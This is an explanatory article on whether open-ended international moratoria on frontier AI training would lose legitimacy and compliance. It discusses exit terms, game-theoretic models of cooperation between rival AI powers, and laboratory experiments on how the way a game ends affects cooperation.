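# Why open-ended moratoria on frontier AI may lose legitimacy and compliance, and which exit terms could prevent it

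## What an open-ended AI halt is and why it might erode

A moratorium is a stop to some activity, presented as temporary by those who declare it. Governments have declared moratoria on nuclear testing and commercial whaling. In AI policy, a moratorium (also called a "halt" or "pause") is a stop to training systems beyond the current frontier, meaning systems more capable than the best that exist today. In training, a developer forms a model's abilities by running vast amounts of data through it. Training at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips, so many proposals set the limit in compute, the computing power used in a training run, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

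Supporters of an open-ended AI halt usually want it to last until AI development has become safe. Many don't specify who would decide that it has, or what would happen then. Critics predict that the disadvantages of waiting would grow, the parties would begin to suspect that the halt mainly serves to hold rivals back, the public would lose patience, and someone would eventually resume training. These predictions are untested because no international AI moratorium has ever existed.

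### What the proposals would stop

One of the most detailed plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about four times the ceiling. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, since developers could otherwise get around the compute cap by training more efficiently. Existing models would stay in use.

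In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, during which the US would try to negotiate a slowdown with China. More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre (*60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

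The heads of the largest AI companies want something milder than an open-ended halt. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and asks for legal speed limits instead. OpenAI wants the industry to agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and wants developers to show adequate safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI does not specify who would enforce those limits or what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

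As of early December 2026, governments are even further from a halt. The US and China agreed in September to hold talks on "super intelligence", as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November their presidents reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Britain wants the G20 to sign an AI compact in 2027. The principles listed in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* include human control, transparency and independent verification, but not a halt. The US may not accept even this compact, since President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated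 Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Three ways to write the ending

The simplest moratorium has an end date, after which it lapses unless somebody renews it. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop for six months.

A moratorium can instead have a usable exit condition, which is an event the parties can recognise when it happens. Lifland's pause comes close to having one. The US would resume development if, and only if, negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. People would argue about whether that had happened, but a government could decide.

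An open-ended moratorium has neither an end date nor an exit condition that the parties believe will be applied. A treaty can therefore contain an exit condition and still be open-ended in practice. Suppose two countries, one of them about seven months ahead in AI, agree to stop "until it is safe". Three years later, the leading country's scientists publish a method for keeping advanced systems under control. It passes every test they can devise, and they announce that the condition is met. Scientists in the other country reply that the tests covered only the old, frozen models, whereas "safe" was supposed to mean the models that come next. Both readings fit the text, and each side knows what the other stands to gain from its own reading. Neither government has to accept the other's experts, and the agreement names no third body to rule on the matter, so the condition does not settle whether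 the halt should end.

Anthropic provided a small real example in November 2026, when it postponed the training of its next model from November to January. It will extend the delay if its security work has not gone well enough by then, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, an opinion piece on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objects that "Anthropic decides what satisfied means". That discretion is unremarkable when a company sets its own schedule, but it would be a serious defect in a halt between rival states.

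A moratorium's exit terms are the provisions that set when, how and by whose decision it loosens, continues or ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes two kinds of condition they may contain: relaxation conditions, which raise the limit on training by a step, and termination conditions, which end the agreement for good.

The best-known complaint that pause proposals lack exit terms concerns Anthropic. In June 2026 the company published a long document on AI systems that build their own successors. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, reads the document as a call for a worldwide pause and asks, "a pause toward what, exactly?" He argues that a pause without exit criteria is "merely a deferral". He wants to know what alignment research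 (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) would have to achieve before work resumed, how well researchers would have to understand the models' inner workings, which institutions would have to exist first, and who would verify any of it. By his account, Anthropic concedes that a pause needs a defined trigger, a condition for ending it and a judge if anyone is to believe in it, but the company proposes none of these.

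An open-ended halt can still be worthwhile if people use the time well, and there is a decent reason to leave its exit terms vague, because nobody yet knows what proof of safety would look like. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would last until AI development is no longer "catastrophically dangerous", possibly for decades. They list things that might count as proof, such as an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems and an established consensus that its methods work, but say the details remain open to debate. An Executive Council, at first just the two rivals, the US and China, would govern the agreement and could decide when to end it, but it would have no settled standard for that decision.

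A narrower version of Hahn's point still holds. Parties that cannot yet say what counts as safe can still specify who will judge safety, by what procedure and by when.

A second objection to the complaint draws on Finke's review of a set of arms and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, which found that none specifies criteria whose fulfilment would void the treaty entirely. If the Biological Weapons Convention can do without such criteria, perhaps an AI treaty can too. But the parties to that convention want biological weapons gone for good, so nobody is waiting for the ban to lift. A moratorium comes with a promise that it will end, and the parties accept its burdens partly because of that promise.

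### Legitimacy, compliance and why states keep agreements

A rule is legitimate when the people bound by it believe they should obey it, even if they would not be punished for breaking it. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road with no cameras treats the traffic code as legitimate.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. The danger could justify an AI halt even if half the states under it regarded it as an American trick, and a halt based on a mistake could enjoy wide support for years. The prediction that legitimacy will erode is about what people believe, so proving that advanced AI is dangerous would not refute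 it.

Writers on the subject usually trace belief in a rule's legitimacy to consent, results and fair procedure. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the first two "input" legitimacy, which a rule gains by reflecting the choices of the governed, and "output" legitimacy, which it gains by solving their problems. Both are hard to maintain during a long halt. Consent weakens when the government that signed loses an election and its successor inherits the burdens. Results are hard to see because a successful halt prevents a catastrophe, and from the outside this looks the same as if the danger had never existed.

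For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed about 1,600 Chicago residents and spoke to roughly half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities legitimate reported obeying the law more, and this belief predicted their behaviour better than the expected risk of punishment did. The belief depended more on whether police and courts had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. Tyler studied individuals, everyday offences and self-reported conduct, so his numbers can't be applied directly to governments. Still, a halt depends on engineers, inspectors, company boards and voters, who are individuals too. If they judge rules by procedure, an open-ended halt is vulnerable because it has no procedure for deciding what they will care about most, which is whether and when to end it. Buchanan and Keohane also think that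 the consent of states is not enough to make an institution legitimate, and ask that it give outsiders the information they need to contest its performance and goals.

Compliance means doing what a rule requires. It differs from participation, which means joining the agreement. A country that hasn't joined an AI agreement can build a data centre of any size without violating it. Compliance also differs from effectiveness, which is whether the rule achieves its purpose. Finke points out that a cap on compute would not stop AI progress even if everyone obeyed it, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under the cap.

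Compliance decay occurs when parties follow a rule less fully over time while it is still formally in force. It can start small, with late reports, a refused inspection, or a research group that renames its project. Defection means breaking the moratorium, secretly or openly. A state that leaves under the agreement's withdrawal clause, after the required notice, has not defected, although the practical effect may be much the same.

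Scholars of international law and politics have two main accounts of why states comply with treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, governments' lack of capacity to do what they promised, and the time that large social and economic changes take. They recommend managing compliance through regular reporting, ways to settle disputes over meaning, and help for parties that fall behind, with only a small role for punishment.

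George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states do keep most of their treaties, but because most treaties require little of them. A state that promises to do roughly what it would have done anyway needs no policing. They call an agreement deep when it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a party can gain by cheating and the stronger the punishment needed to deter it.

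The two accounts disagree about how much exit terms could do for an AI halt. On the management account of Chayes and Chayes, "until it is safe" is a clear case of ambiguous wording, and a clear condition with a named judge would remove one of the main causes of breach. The enforcement account of Downs and his colleagues would expect less from better drafting. A state that stops work on what it regards as the most valuable technology of the century has signed about as deep an agreement as there could be, and a well-written exit clause does not reduce what a state gains by cheating. In Finke's scenario, which he chose to be pessimistic, great powers that break the agreement face only minor material penalties, and the main deterrent is damage to their reputation. If that is right, the worry raised by the enforcement account outweighs the reassurance offered by the management account.

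### The erosion argument, step by step

The prediction is easier to examine as a numbered argument.

1. The longer a halt lasts, the more each party gives up by observing it, and the more it costs to check on the others.
2. With no agreed way out, the parties grow more suspicious of one another's conduct and motives.
3. As the costs become visible and the end comes no nearer, the public and the regulated firms lose the belief that the halt has a right to be obeyed.
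4. At some point one party expects more from resuming than from waiting, and defects.
5. Others follow, and the halt collapses without anyone having established that AI is safe.
6. Good exit terms would have prevented this, or at least delayed it.

Scher and colleagues, who advocate a halt, concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up the American lead and burden industry and financial markets. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below the threshold at which monitoring begins. They propose restricting the research that drives this trend, which has drawbacks of its own. Nora Belrose, a critic of pauses, argued in a 2023 debate summarised in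 Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that enforcement gets harder every year as training hardware becomes cheaper and smaller.

Parties to a halt may suspect each other of cheating or of having self-interested motives, and people tend to confuse the two suspicions. Scher and colleagues expect the US and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they design inspections to deal with this. Inspectors can establish that a rival is not training a model, but not whether it wants the halt to continue out of concern about safety or because the halt suits it. Hahn raises this doubt about the companies, noting that those best placed to argue for a pause also have the most at stake in how development continues; Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing days before its document appeared. Exit terms might reduce suspicion about motives, because a party that has agreed in advance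 on a condition for ending the halt, and on who judges whether it has been met, has less room to prolong the halt for its own ends.

A halt can probably survive some suspicion of cheating, since arms-control agreements have outlasted years of mutual accusation. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that a freeze "fails the moment one suspects defection", which seems too strong. A halt's survival depends on whether a cheat could gain a decisive lead before the others noticed and responded, and that depends on chips, inspectors and the speed of training.

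The premise that the public will support a halt has the least evidence specific to AI. Finke finds support for limits on AI plausible in the US and Britain but notes that data from most other countries are sparse. Polls taken before any restriction exists are also weak evidence of how much support it would have in its fifth year. Astral Codex Ten expects people who dislike AI to back a ban until it interferes with their laptops and gaming machines. Belrose predicted that the question of when to lift a pause would become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. Both predictions are guesses, and the same debate also produced the opposite fear, that a pause would outlive its purpose and become permanent.

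A government could sincerely want the halt to hold and still break it out of fear that someone else already has. Scher and colleagues describe leaders weighing the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the agreement against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building the system themselves.

The steps can reinforce one another, and in more than one order. A party that finds waiting burdensome will assume that its rivals do too, and begin to doubt that they are waiting. Suspicion leads to demands for more intrusive inspections, which cost money and annoy the people inspected. A government whose voters have lost interest spends less on enforcement, so small breaches go unpunished, and foreign intelligence services notice. But the sequence is not inevitable. Reliable inspections could break it at the second step, and a frightening accident could quickly renew public support.

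A halt without usable exit terms cannot end under its own rules, so it can end only through a new agreement among the parties or through breakdown. This is the only part of the argument that is true by definition, and the rest is empirical. Whether the drawbacks of waiting grow faster than the benefits depends on the technology and on what safety researchers do with the time. Other long restrictions can help show whether support fades and whether faded support leads to breaches.

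The case for exit terms depends on step 6, which is the hardest step to establish. Steps 1 to 5 could all be true even of a halt with a clear ending. An end date may also add a danger, since developers who expect the halt to lapse can spend its last months preparing to sprint, as Finke warns. Evidence for step 6 has to compare halts that had usable exit terms with halts that lacked them, rather than just list moratoria that failed.

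## Does a known end date help or hurt cooperation? Game theory and laboratory tests

The best-known result in game theory about end dates counts against them. By a standard argument, if two rivals know exactly when their agreement will lapse, neither will keep it even on the first day, but they may indefinitely keep an agreement with no known end date. By that reasoning, an open-ended AI halt should hold up better than one with a deadline, which is nearly the opposite of the erosion argument.

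### When restraint pays

The reasoning starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by breaking a bargain whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a version for two AI powers that have agreed to pause. What each country gets depends on what both do:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
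|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Race** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan chose the inputs behind these numbers for illustration, not as estimates. They include a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries hold back, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Gan also assumes that a country that races undetected wins sole control of the technology, worth four times everything else the country would enjoy without a catastrophe.

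If the countries faced this choice only once, each would race, because racing gives it a higher payoff whether the other country pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or races (1.0 rather than 0.6). Both would end up with 1.0, when they could have had 2.5 by pausing.

Repetition can change that. Suppose the countries choose again each round, and a round lasts three months. Each holds back until it notices the other racing, then races forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a country gives to the next round relative to the current one. δ can be low because the country's leaders are impatient or because they doubt there will be a next round.

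Now suppose that cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds. During those rounds the cheat gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, a gain of 0.7 each time. Afterwards it gets 1.0 instead of 2.5, a loss of 1.5 each time. Once later rounds are discounted, the first k rounds carry a share 1 − δ^k of the total weight and all the rest carry δ^k, so holding back pays when

1.5 × δ^k ≥ 0.7 × (1 − δ^k), which simplifies to δ^k ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.318.

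So δ must be at least 0.32 if the rival notices after one round, 0.56 if it takes two rounds and 0.75 if it takes four. With three-month rounds, four rounds is a year. A government that expects to get away with cheating for a year will therefore hold back only if it cares about next year at least a third as much as about this one. A patient state could manage that easily, but a leader who faces an election in the spring, or who thinks the halt is about to collapse anyway, might not. (Gan's own game covers a single review, with no repetition, but the same fraction turns up there. To deter cheating, a country must face at least a 32% chance that its rival will catch it in time.)

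Under the same condition, if waiting became more of a burden and the payoff from mutual restraint fell from 2.5 to 2.0, the required δ would rise from 0.32 to 0.55 with one-round detection, and from 0.75 to 0.86 with four-round detection. This supports the first step of the erosion argument, but the increase comes from the burden of waiting and doesn't depend on whether there is an end date.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a picture of the AI race because it assumes that losing control of a superintelligent system would harm a country less than winning the race would benefit it. An uncontrolled system threatens its developer as well as the rival, so if leaders fear it enough, racing is no longer always the better choice. Gan's numbers are close to that point. If a lone racer ran a 35% risk of catastrophe instead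 of 20%, the payoff from secret racing would be 2.45, slightly less than from mutual restraint. Neither country would then want to cheat on a rival that was holding back, even in the last week of a halt. Each would still race if it expected the other to, so they would need assurance of each other's restraint more than punishment for cheating. The essay takes current investment as a sign that governments are not yet this frightened.

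### Why a known last round unravels cooperation

Suppose the two countries agree to a halt of exactly ten rounds. Both race in round ten, because no later round remains in which to punish cheating. In round nine, each knows that the other will race in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so holding back earns no reward and both race then too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to round one. This argument, called backward induction, gives the same result for a halt of a thousand rounds.

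An open-ended halt has no last round from which the reasoning could start. This complicates the argument that exit terms would save a halt, because a fixed date, the simplest exit term, seems to remove the threat that keeps the parties to the agreement.

But the argument makes the strong assumption that the last round is common knowledge, meaning that both countries know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, attaches little practical importance to last-round effects because they can disappear when the model changes slightly, for example when the final date is not common knowledge. The design in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2012) makes such a change by telling one player the true number of rounds and the other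 a number that is five too low. Both know that the game will end, and each knows that the other knows this, but the last round is not common knowledge. Cooperation until the second-last round can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone.

A treaty's end date is also rarely a last round in the theory's sense. Rivals go on trading, negotiating and threatening each other after a halt lapses, so they keep some means of punishing a country that cheated in the halt's final months. Many end dates also come with an option to renew. Suppose a halt comes up for renewal after every round, and perfectly patient parties expect renewal with probability q. Then q replaces δ in the condition above, and the halt can hold if the chance of renewal is at least 32% when cheating is detected within a round, or 75% when detection takes four rounds. So a deadline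 with a good chance of renewal can support restraint about as well as no deadline, if inspectors detect cheating quickly.

An exit condition can work in the same way. If nobody can predict when researchers will pass an agreed safety test, any round might be followed by another, so the threat of punishment still deters defection. But if the test becomes a formality with a known date, each party again has a reason to restart development early.

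### Bargaining over who is frozen where

A long horizon makes it harder for two countries to agree on a halt. Fearon models international cooperation as two linked games. In the first, a bargaining game, two states each prefer a different one of two possible deals. Each can hold out in the hope that the other gives in, but both are worse off until one does. Once one concedes, they start the second game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cheating goes unnoticed for some time.

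His results on enforcement agree with the condition above: a deal is easier to keep when states care more about the future, when they detect cheating faster and when cheating gains them less. But patience also makes them tougher bargainers. A state that expects to live under a deal for decades has more to gain from the better version, and less to lose by waiting another year for it. When the states do not settle at once, the average time to agreement is

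(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the distance between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are each state's yearly costs of having no deal, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. In Fearon's example the distance is 1, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10% a year. The formula gives an average wait of one year, and the chance of agreement within the first year is 63%. If the states were more patient and discounted at 5%, the average wait would double to two years and the chance of a deal in the first year would fall to 39%.

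States negotiating an AI halt would be bargaining over the positions in which they are frozen. The leader would want everyone to stop now, while the follower would want to catch up first or get something in return for staying behind. That difference would hardly justify a year of negotiation if the freeze lasted six months. But a freeze that might last decades could settle which country leads in AI for a generation, so both would have reason to hold out for better terms, and the race would continue in the meantime. Fearon finds that states agree sooner, on average, when the gains from cooperation will be available only for a limited time. A fixed term might therefore get a halt signed earlier, even if it makes the last months harder to police.

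The model also implies that lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. A country frozen in second place would need closer monitoring or compensation.

Fearon's result depends on states having only two deals to choose from. In practice they can offer compromises, and he concedes that bargaining theory then gives no clear answer. If both sides know each other's interests fully and can propose any split, they usually agree at once, however patient they are. If they lack that knowledge, they may still hold out to prove that they can wait. He reads case studies on trade, finance and arms control as showing that deciding who backs down often gives states at least as much trouble as fear of cheating. But he warns that such studies look mostly at serious negotiations, and states don't negotiate seriously about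 deals they expect to be unenforceable. They may instead sign vague ones for political purposes, and "until it is safe" could well be wording of that kind.

### A race against a moving safety line

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country can only stop or race, and the danger never changes. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model developers that can choose any speed while safety research advances in the background. The developers are two profit-maximising firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the US and China.

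At every moment each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk grows or stays the same as the distance increases. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The firms care only about their profits, so any concern for the rest of humanity would make restraint easier than the model suggests.

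Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under "racing", both firms go at full speed forever. Under "pacing", two equally capable firms advance at the same speed as the threshold if they are on it, and stop until it catches up if they are moderately above it. A firm that has fallen behind races to draw level, and the leader decides when to stop and let it catch up.

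Whether the firms can sustain pacing depends on how the danger compares with the growth they give up. Take the simplest case, in which the risk above the threshold is a constant λ per unit of time. A firm that slows down from full speed to g loses profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down too, it gets (1 − g)β of that back, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). This gives three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The danger is too small to justify the lost growth even when both firms slow down.
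- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Except at the lower boundary, where they are indifferent, level firms on the threshold prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will.

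When the risk grows with distance, an "effective hazard" replaces λ. This is the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing risk.

One example in the paper sets α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. For two level firms on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.40 per unit of starting profit and racing forever about 0.345, so both would rather pace. But if one firm is slightly ahead and the other always races, the leader gets 0.3396 by keeping to the threshold until its rival draws level and then resuming racing, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. The leader therefore keeps racing, although the difference is tiny.

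The middle case matters most for the erosion argument. Pacing can collapse there simply because each firm comes to expect the other to race, even if the danger, the profits and the rules stay the same. Suspicion, which looked like a side effect of a long halt in the numbered argument, can cause this collapse by itself.

Secrecy makes this worse. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a firm keeps new models inside the company for a time L before deploying them, and the models affect profits and risk only once deployed. A firm can use that time to race unseen and build a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. Pacing fails at any lag, however short, when the danger is low, and survives any lag when the danger is high. In between, pacing survives only if the lag is below some limit, provided that the risk has a ceiling below (1 − g)α.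 With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, the limit from their formula is about 0.61 of the model's time units. If the risk is 0.7, the limit falls to about 0.20, so firms need more openness from each other when they think AI is less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an outside evaluator working inside the company could shorten the lag, and give as an example METR, which assesses the risks of frontier models.

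Pacing in this model has no end date. In the middle case, the threat that both firms will race forever after any breach can sustain it, so the model agrees with the older theory that restraint doesn't need a deadline. But the limit rises whenever the safety threshold does, so pacing resembles a halt with a relaxation condition that everyone can see working, rather than an open-ended halt. Pacing also depends on the speed of safety progress. With a constant risk of 0.9 and the same α and β, the firms can sustain pacing when the threshold rises at half of full speed, but not when g drops below 0.1. Parties therefore have less reason to stay in a halt if safety research stalls while it is in force.

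The model makes restraint easier by assuming that both firms can see exactly where the threshold is, which they would argue about in an AI halt. It also assumes that the threshold rises by itself, without anyone paying for the research. Pacing also has to begin in time, because if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the wait becomes too long and too dangerous, and the firms prefer to race.

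### Do people unravel?

Laboratory experiments can test whether people reason backwards from an end date, as the theory assumes, but not how often states would keep a halt. Most of the participants were students playing for small sums. They decided alone, with no ministries, elections or companies to answer to, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemmas the experimenter told them truthfully what their partner had done. Their payoffs also stayed the same throughout, whereas a halted AI race would become easier to restart as computing power grew. Cooperation might unravel faster among governments than among students, because governments employ people to think several moves ahead, or it might last longer, because they have reputations and long relationships to protect.

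Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, ran the cleanest comparison of games with known and random endings. Students played prisoner's dilemmas and never met the same partner in more than one game. In half of the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the game went on. In the others, the number of rounds was fixed and known, and matched the average length of the random games. Students cooperated 9% of the time in one-shot games and 38% of the time when the chance of another round was three in four. They also cooperated more in random games than in fixed ones, starting from the first round. In the last round of fixed games, cooperation was about as low as in one-shot games. The gap widened as students played more games, because cooperation in fixed games started above 20% and fell, while in some of the random games it rose.

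Dal Bó also used two slightly different payoff tables. For a game in which players notice cheating after one round, the condition derived above requires δ to be at least 0.54 with one table and 0.45 with the other. With a continuation chance of one half, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only with the second table. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of cases when cooperation was an equilibrium, and in less than 3% when it was not. This suggests that the condition partly predicts how people behave, although a 19% rate of mutual cooperation would still be poor for a treaty.

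A second experiment found much less. Normann and Wallace (2012), in *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma experiment*, compared a known end, an unknown end and two random endings, and found no significant effect on average cooperation. Their earlier draft, *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (2004), gives figures for 80 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, with ten pairs under each rule. Every pair played at least 22 rounds, and each pair played only one game. Cooperation over those rounds was:

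| How the game ended | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| After 22 rounds, as announced | 41.8% |
| At an unannounced point | 51.1% |
| At random, with a 1 in 6 chance of going on after each round from the 22nd | 60.0% |
| At random, with a 5 in 6 chance of going on after each round from the 22nd | 61.3% |

With ten pairs per rule, even the gap of almost 20 points between the top and bottom rows could be chance, so the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that the ending made no difference. The comparison between the two random endings is more informative. In theory, cooperation can survive with a 5 in 6 chance of continuing and must fail with a 1 in 6 chance, yet the students behaved almost identically under both. When the end was announced, cooperation fell significantly in the last three rounds, with no comparable drop under the other rules.

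Practice may explain why the two experiments had different results. Dal Bó's students played several games with new partners and could learn from being cheated near the end. Normann and Wallace's students played once, and the published version suggests that people may need repetition before backward induction affects them. An AI halt would probably happen only once, so in that respect it is closer to Normann and Wallace's experiment, where the known end hurt cooperation only in the last stretch.

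Two larger studies support this. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) re-analysed earlier experiments and reported a new one. In the new experiment, people played a game of four or eight rounds at least 20 times, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult. Players settled into cooperating up to a certain round and defecting after it. With experience they began defecting earlier, as backward induction implies, but this change was slow. At the start, people cooperated more when the game was longer and the payoffs made cooperation easier, although in theory neither should matter once the end is known.

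*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao et al., 2017) tested whether this slow unravelling ever reaches the first round. Over 20 weekdays, 94 people each played up to 400 ten-round games. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, then stopped shifting. Roughly 40% of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected or the end was near, even though it cost them money. In simulations, a large enough minority of such players could halt the unravelling permanently. Two superpowers have no larger group that could contain such a minority, so each would have to judge whether its only rival is that kind of player.

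The experiments suggest that a known end date puts cooperation at risk in the final part of an agreement but leaves most of the earlier part intact. This is less damage than the theory implies, but it could still be serious for AI, where a few months of secret work might decide the race. The experiments also don't support the claim that open-endedness itself causes defection. Where the ending made a clear difference, participants cooperated more without a known last round.

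### Decay without a deadline

Cooperation can decline for reasons unrelated to the end date. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* (2010), Fischbacher and Gächter studied 140 students in Zurich who played ten rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round. Everyone received 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute them to a common project, which paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. Each individual earned the most by contributing nothing, even though the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything.

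The researchers first asked students how much they would each give for every amount the others might give. Most would give more if the others did, but on average they wanted to give somewhat less than the others, which is enough to make contributions decline. If everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the last round, contributions that start at 10 tokens each fall to about 3 after five rounds. According to Fischbacher and Gächter, contributions would fall even in a group without any outright free riders.

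This is the best laboratory evidence for compliance decay, and it suggests that small shortfalls are dangerous because others respond by doing less themselves. It doesn't show whether a clear exit would slow the decline. A ban on large training runs may also be less vulnerable to this decay than a token game, since a country either starts a forbidden run or doesn't. The less clear-cut duties that accompany a halt, such as reporting research or admitting inspectors, leave more room for doing slightly less than the other side.

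Position in the race can also matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind were more likely to act unsafely. In each round, players chose between a safe move, which lost them 1 point and took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which lost them nothing and took them one and a half steps. The winner received 100 points. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of stopping after each round, so the experiment can't compare a known end date with an uncertain one. But if falling behind makes people reckless, a halt that keeps one party in second place has to contend with that recklessness as well as the incentives in Fearon's model.

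The last group of experiments concerns the word "safe". In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg had 400 students play in groups of ten, in which everyone lost money if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew where it was, even if they were unsure how bad the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when they knew only a range within which the threshold lay. Players who know the threshold can see that their own share may decide whether the group reaches it, so giving is in their interest as long as others give. When the threshold is unknown, holding back a little raises the risk only slightly, so everyone is tempted to do it.

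Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become uncontrollable, if it would at all, so an AI halt resembles the version of the experiment in which groups failed. Convincing governments that the catastrophe would be terrible may do less than proponents hope, because the groups did not fail due to uncertainty about the size of the loss. Writing a number into the treaty is not enough either. Barrett and Dannenberg offer their result to explain why countries agree on collective climate goals and then act as if they were blind to the danger. Their follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), found that narrowing the range of uncertainty helped only once the range was fairly small, after which groups often succeeded. Research into where the danger begins would therefore help keep parties in an AI halt, as well as eventually help them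 leave it.

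## Models of an AI pause while computing power and the cost of waiting grow

Most of the games and experiments above kept the same rewards from round to round, but conditions would change during a real halt. Factories would keep delivering chips, researchers would find cheaper ways to train a given model, and people would keep dying of diseases that a more capable system might help cure. Gan, whose payoffs appeared in the repeated game, models a pause between two countries as computing power grows. In his main example, the pause stops being worthwhile after about a year and a half.

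### How long a follower needs to catch up

One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ months.

The follower needs about twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, even though the leader is only six months ahead. Diffusion supplies about 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap closes because there is less left to borrow. The follower then has to rely mostly on its own slower research to cover the last stretch.

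The six and twelve months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan derived the 81% by fitting the model to them, and he did not measure any of the three figures.

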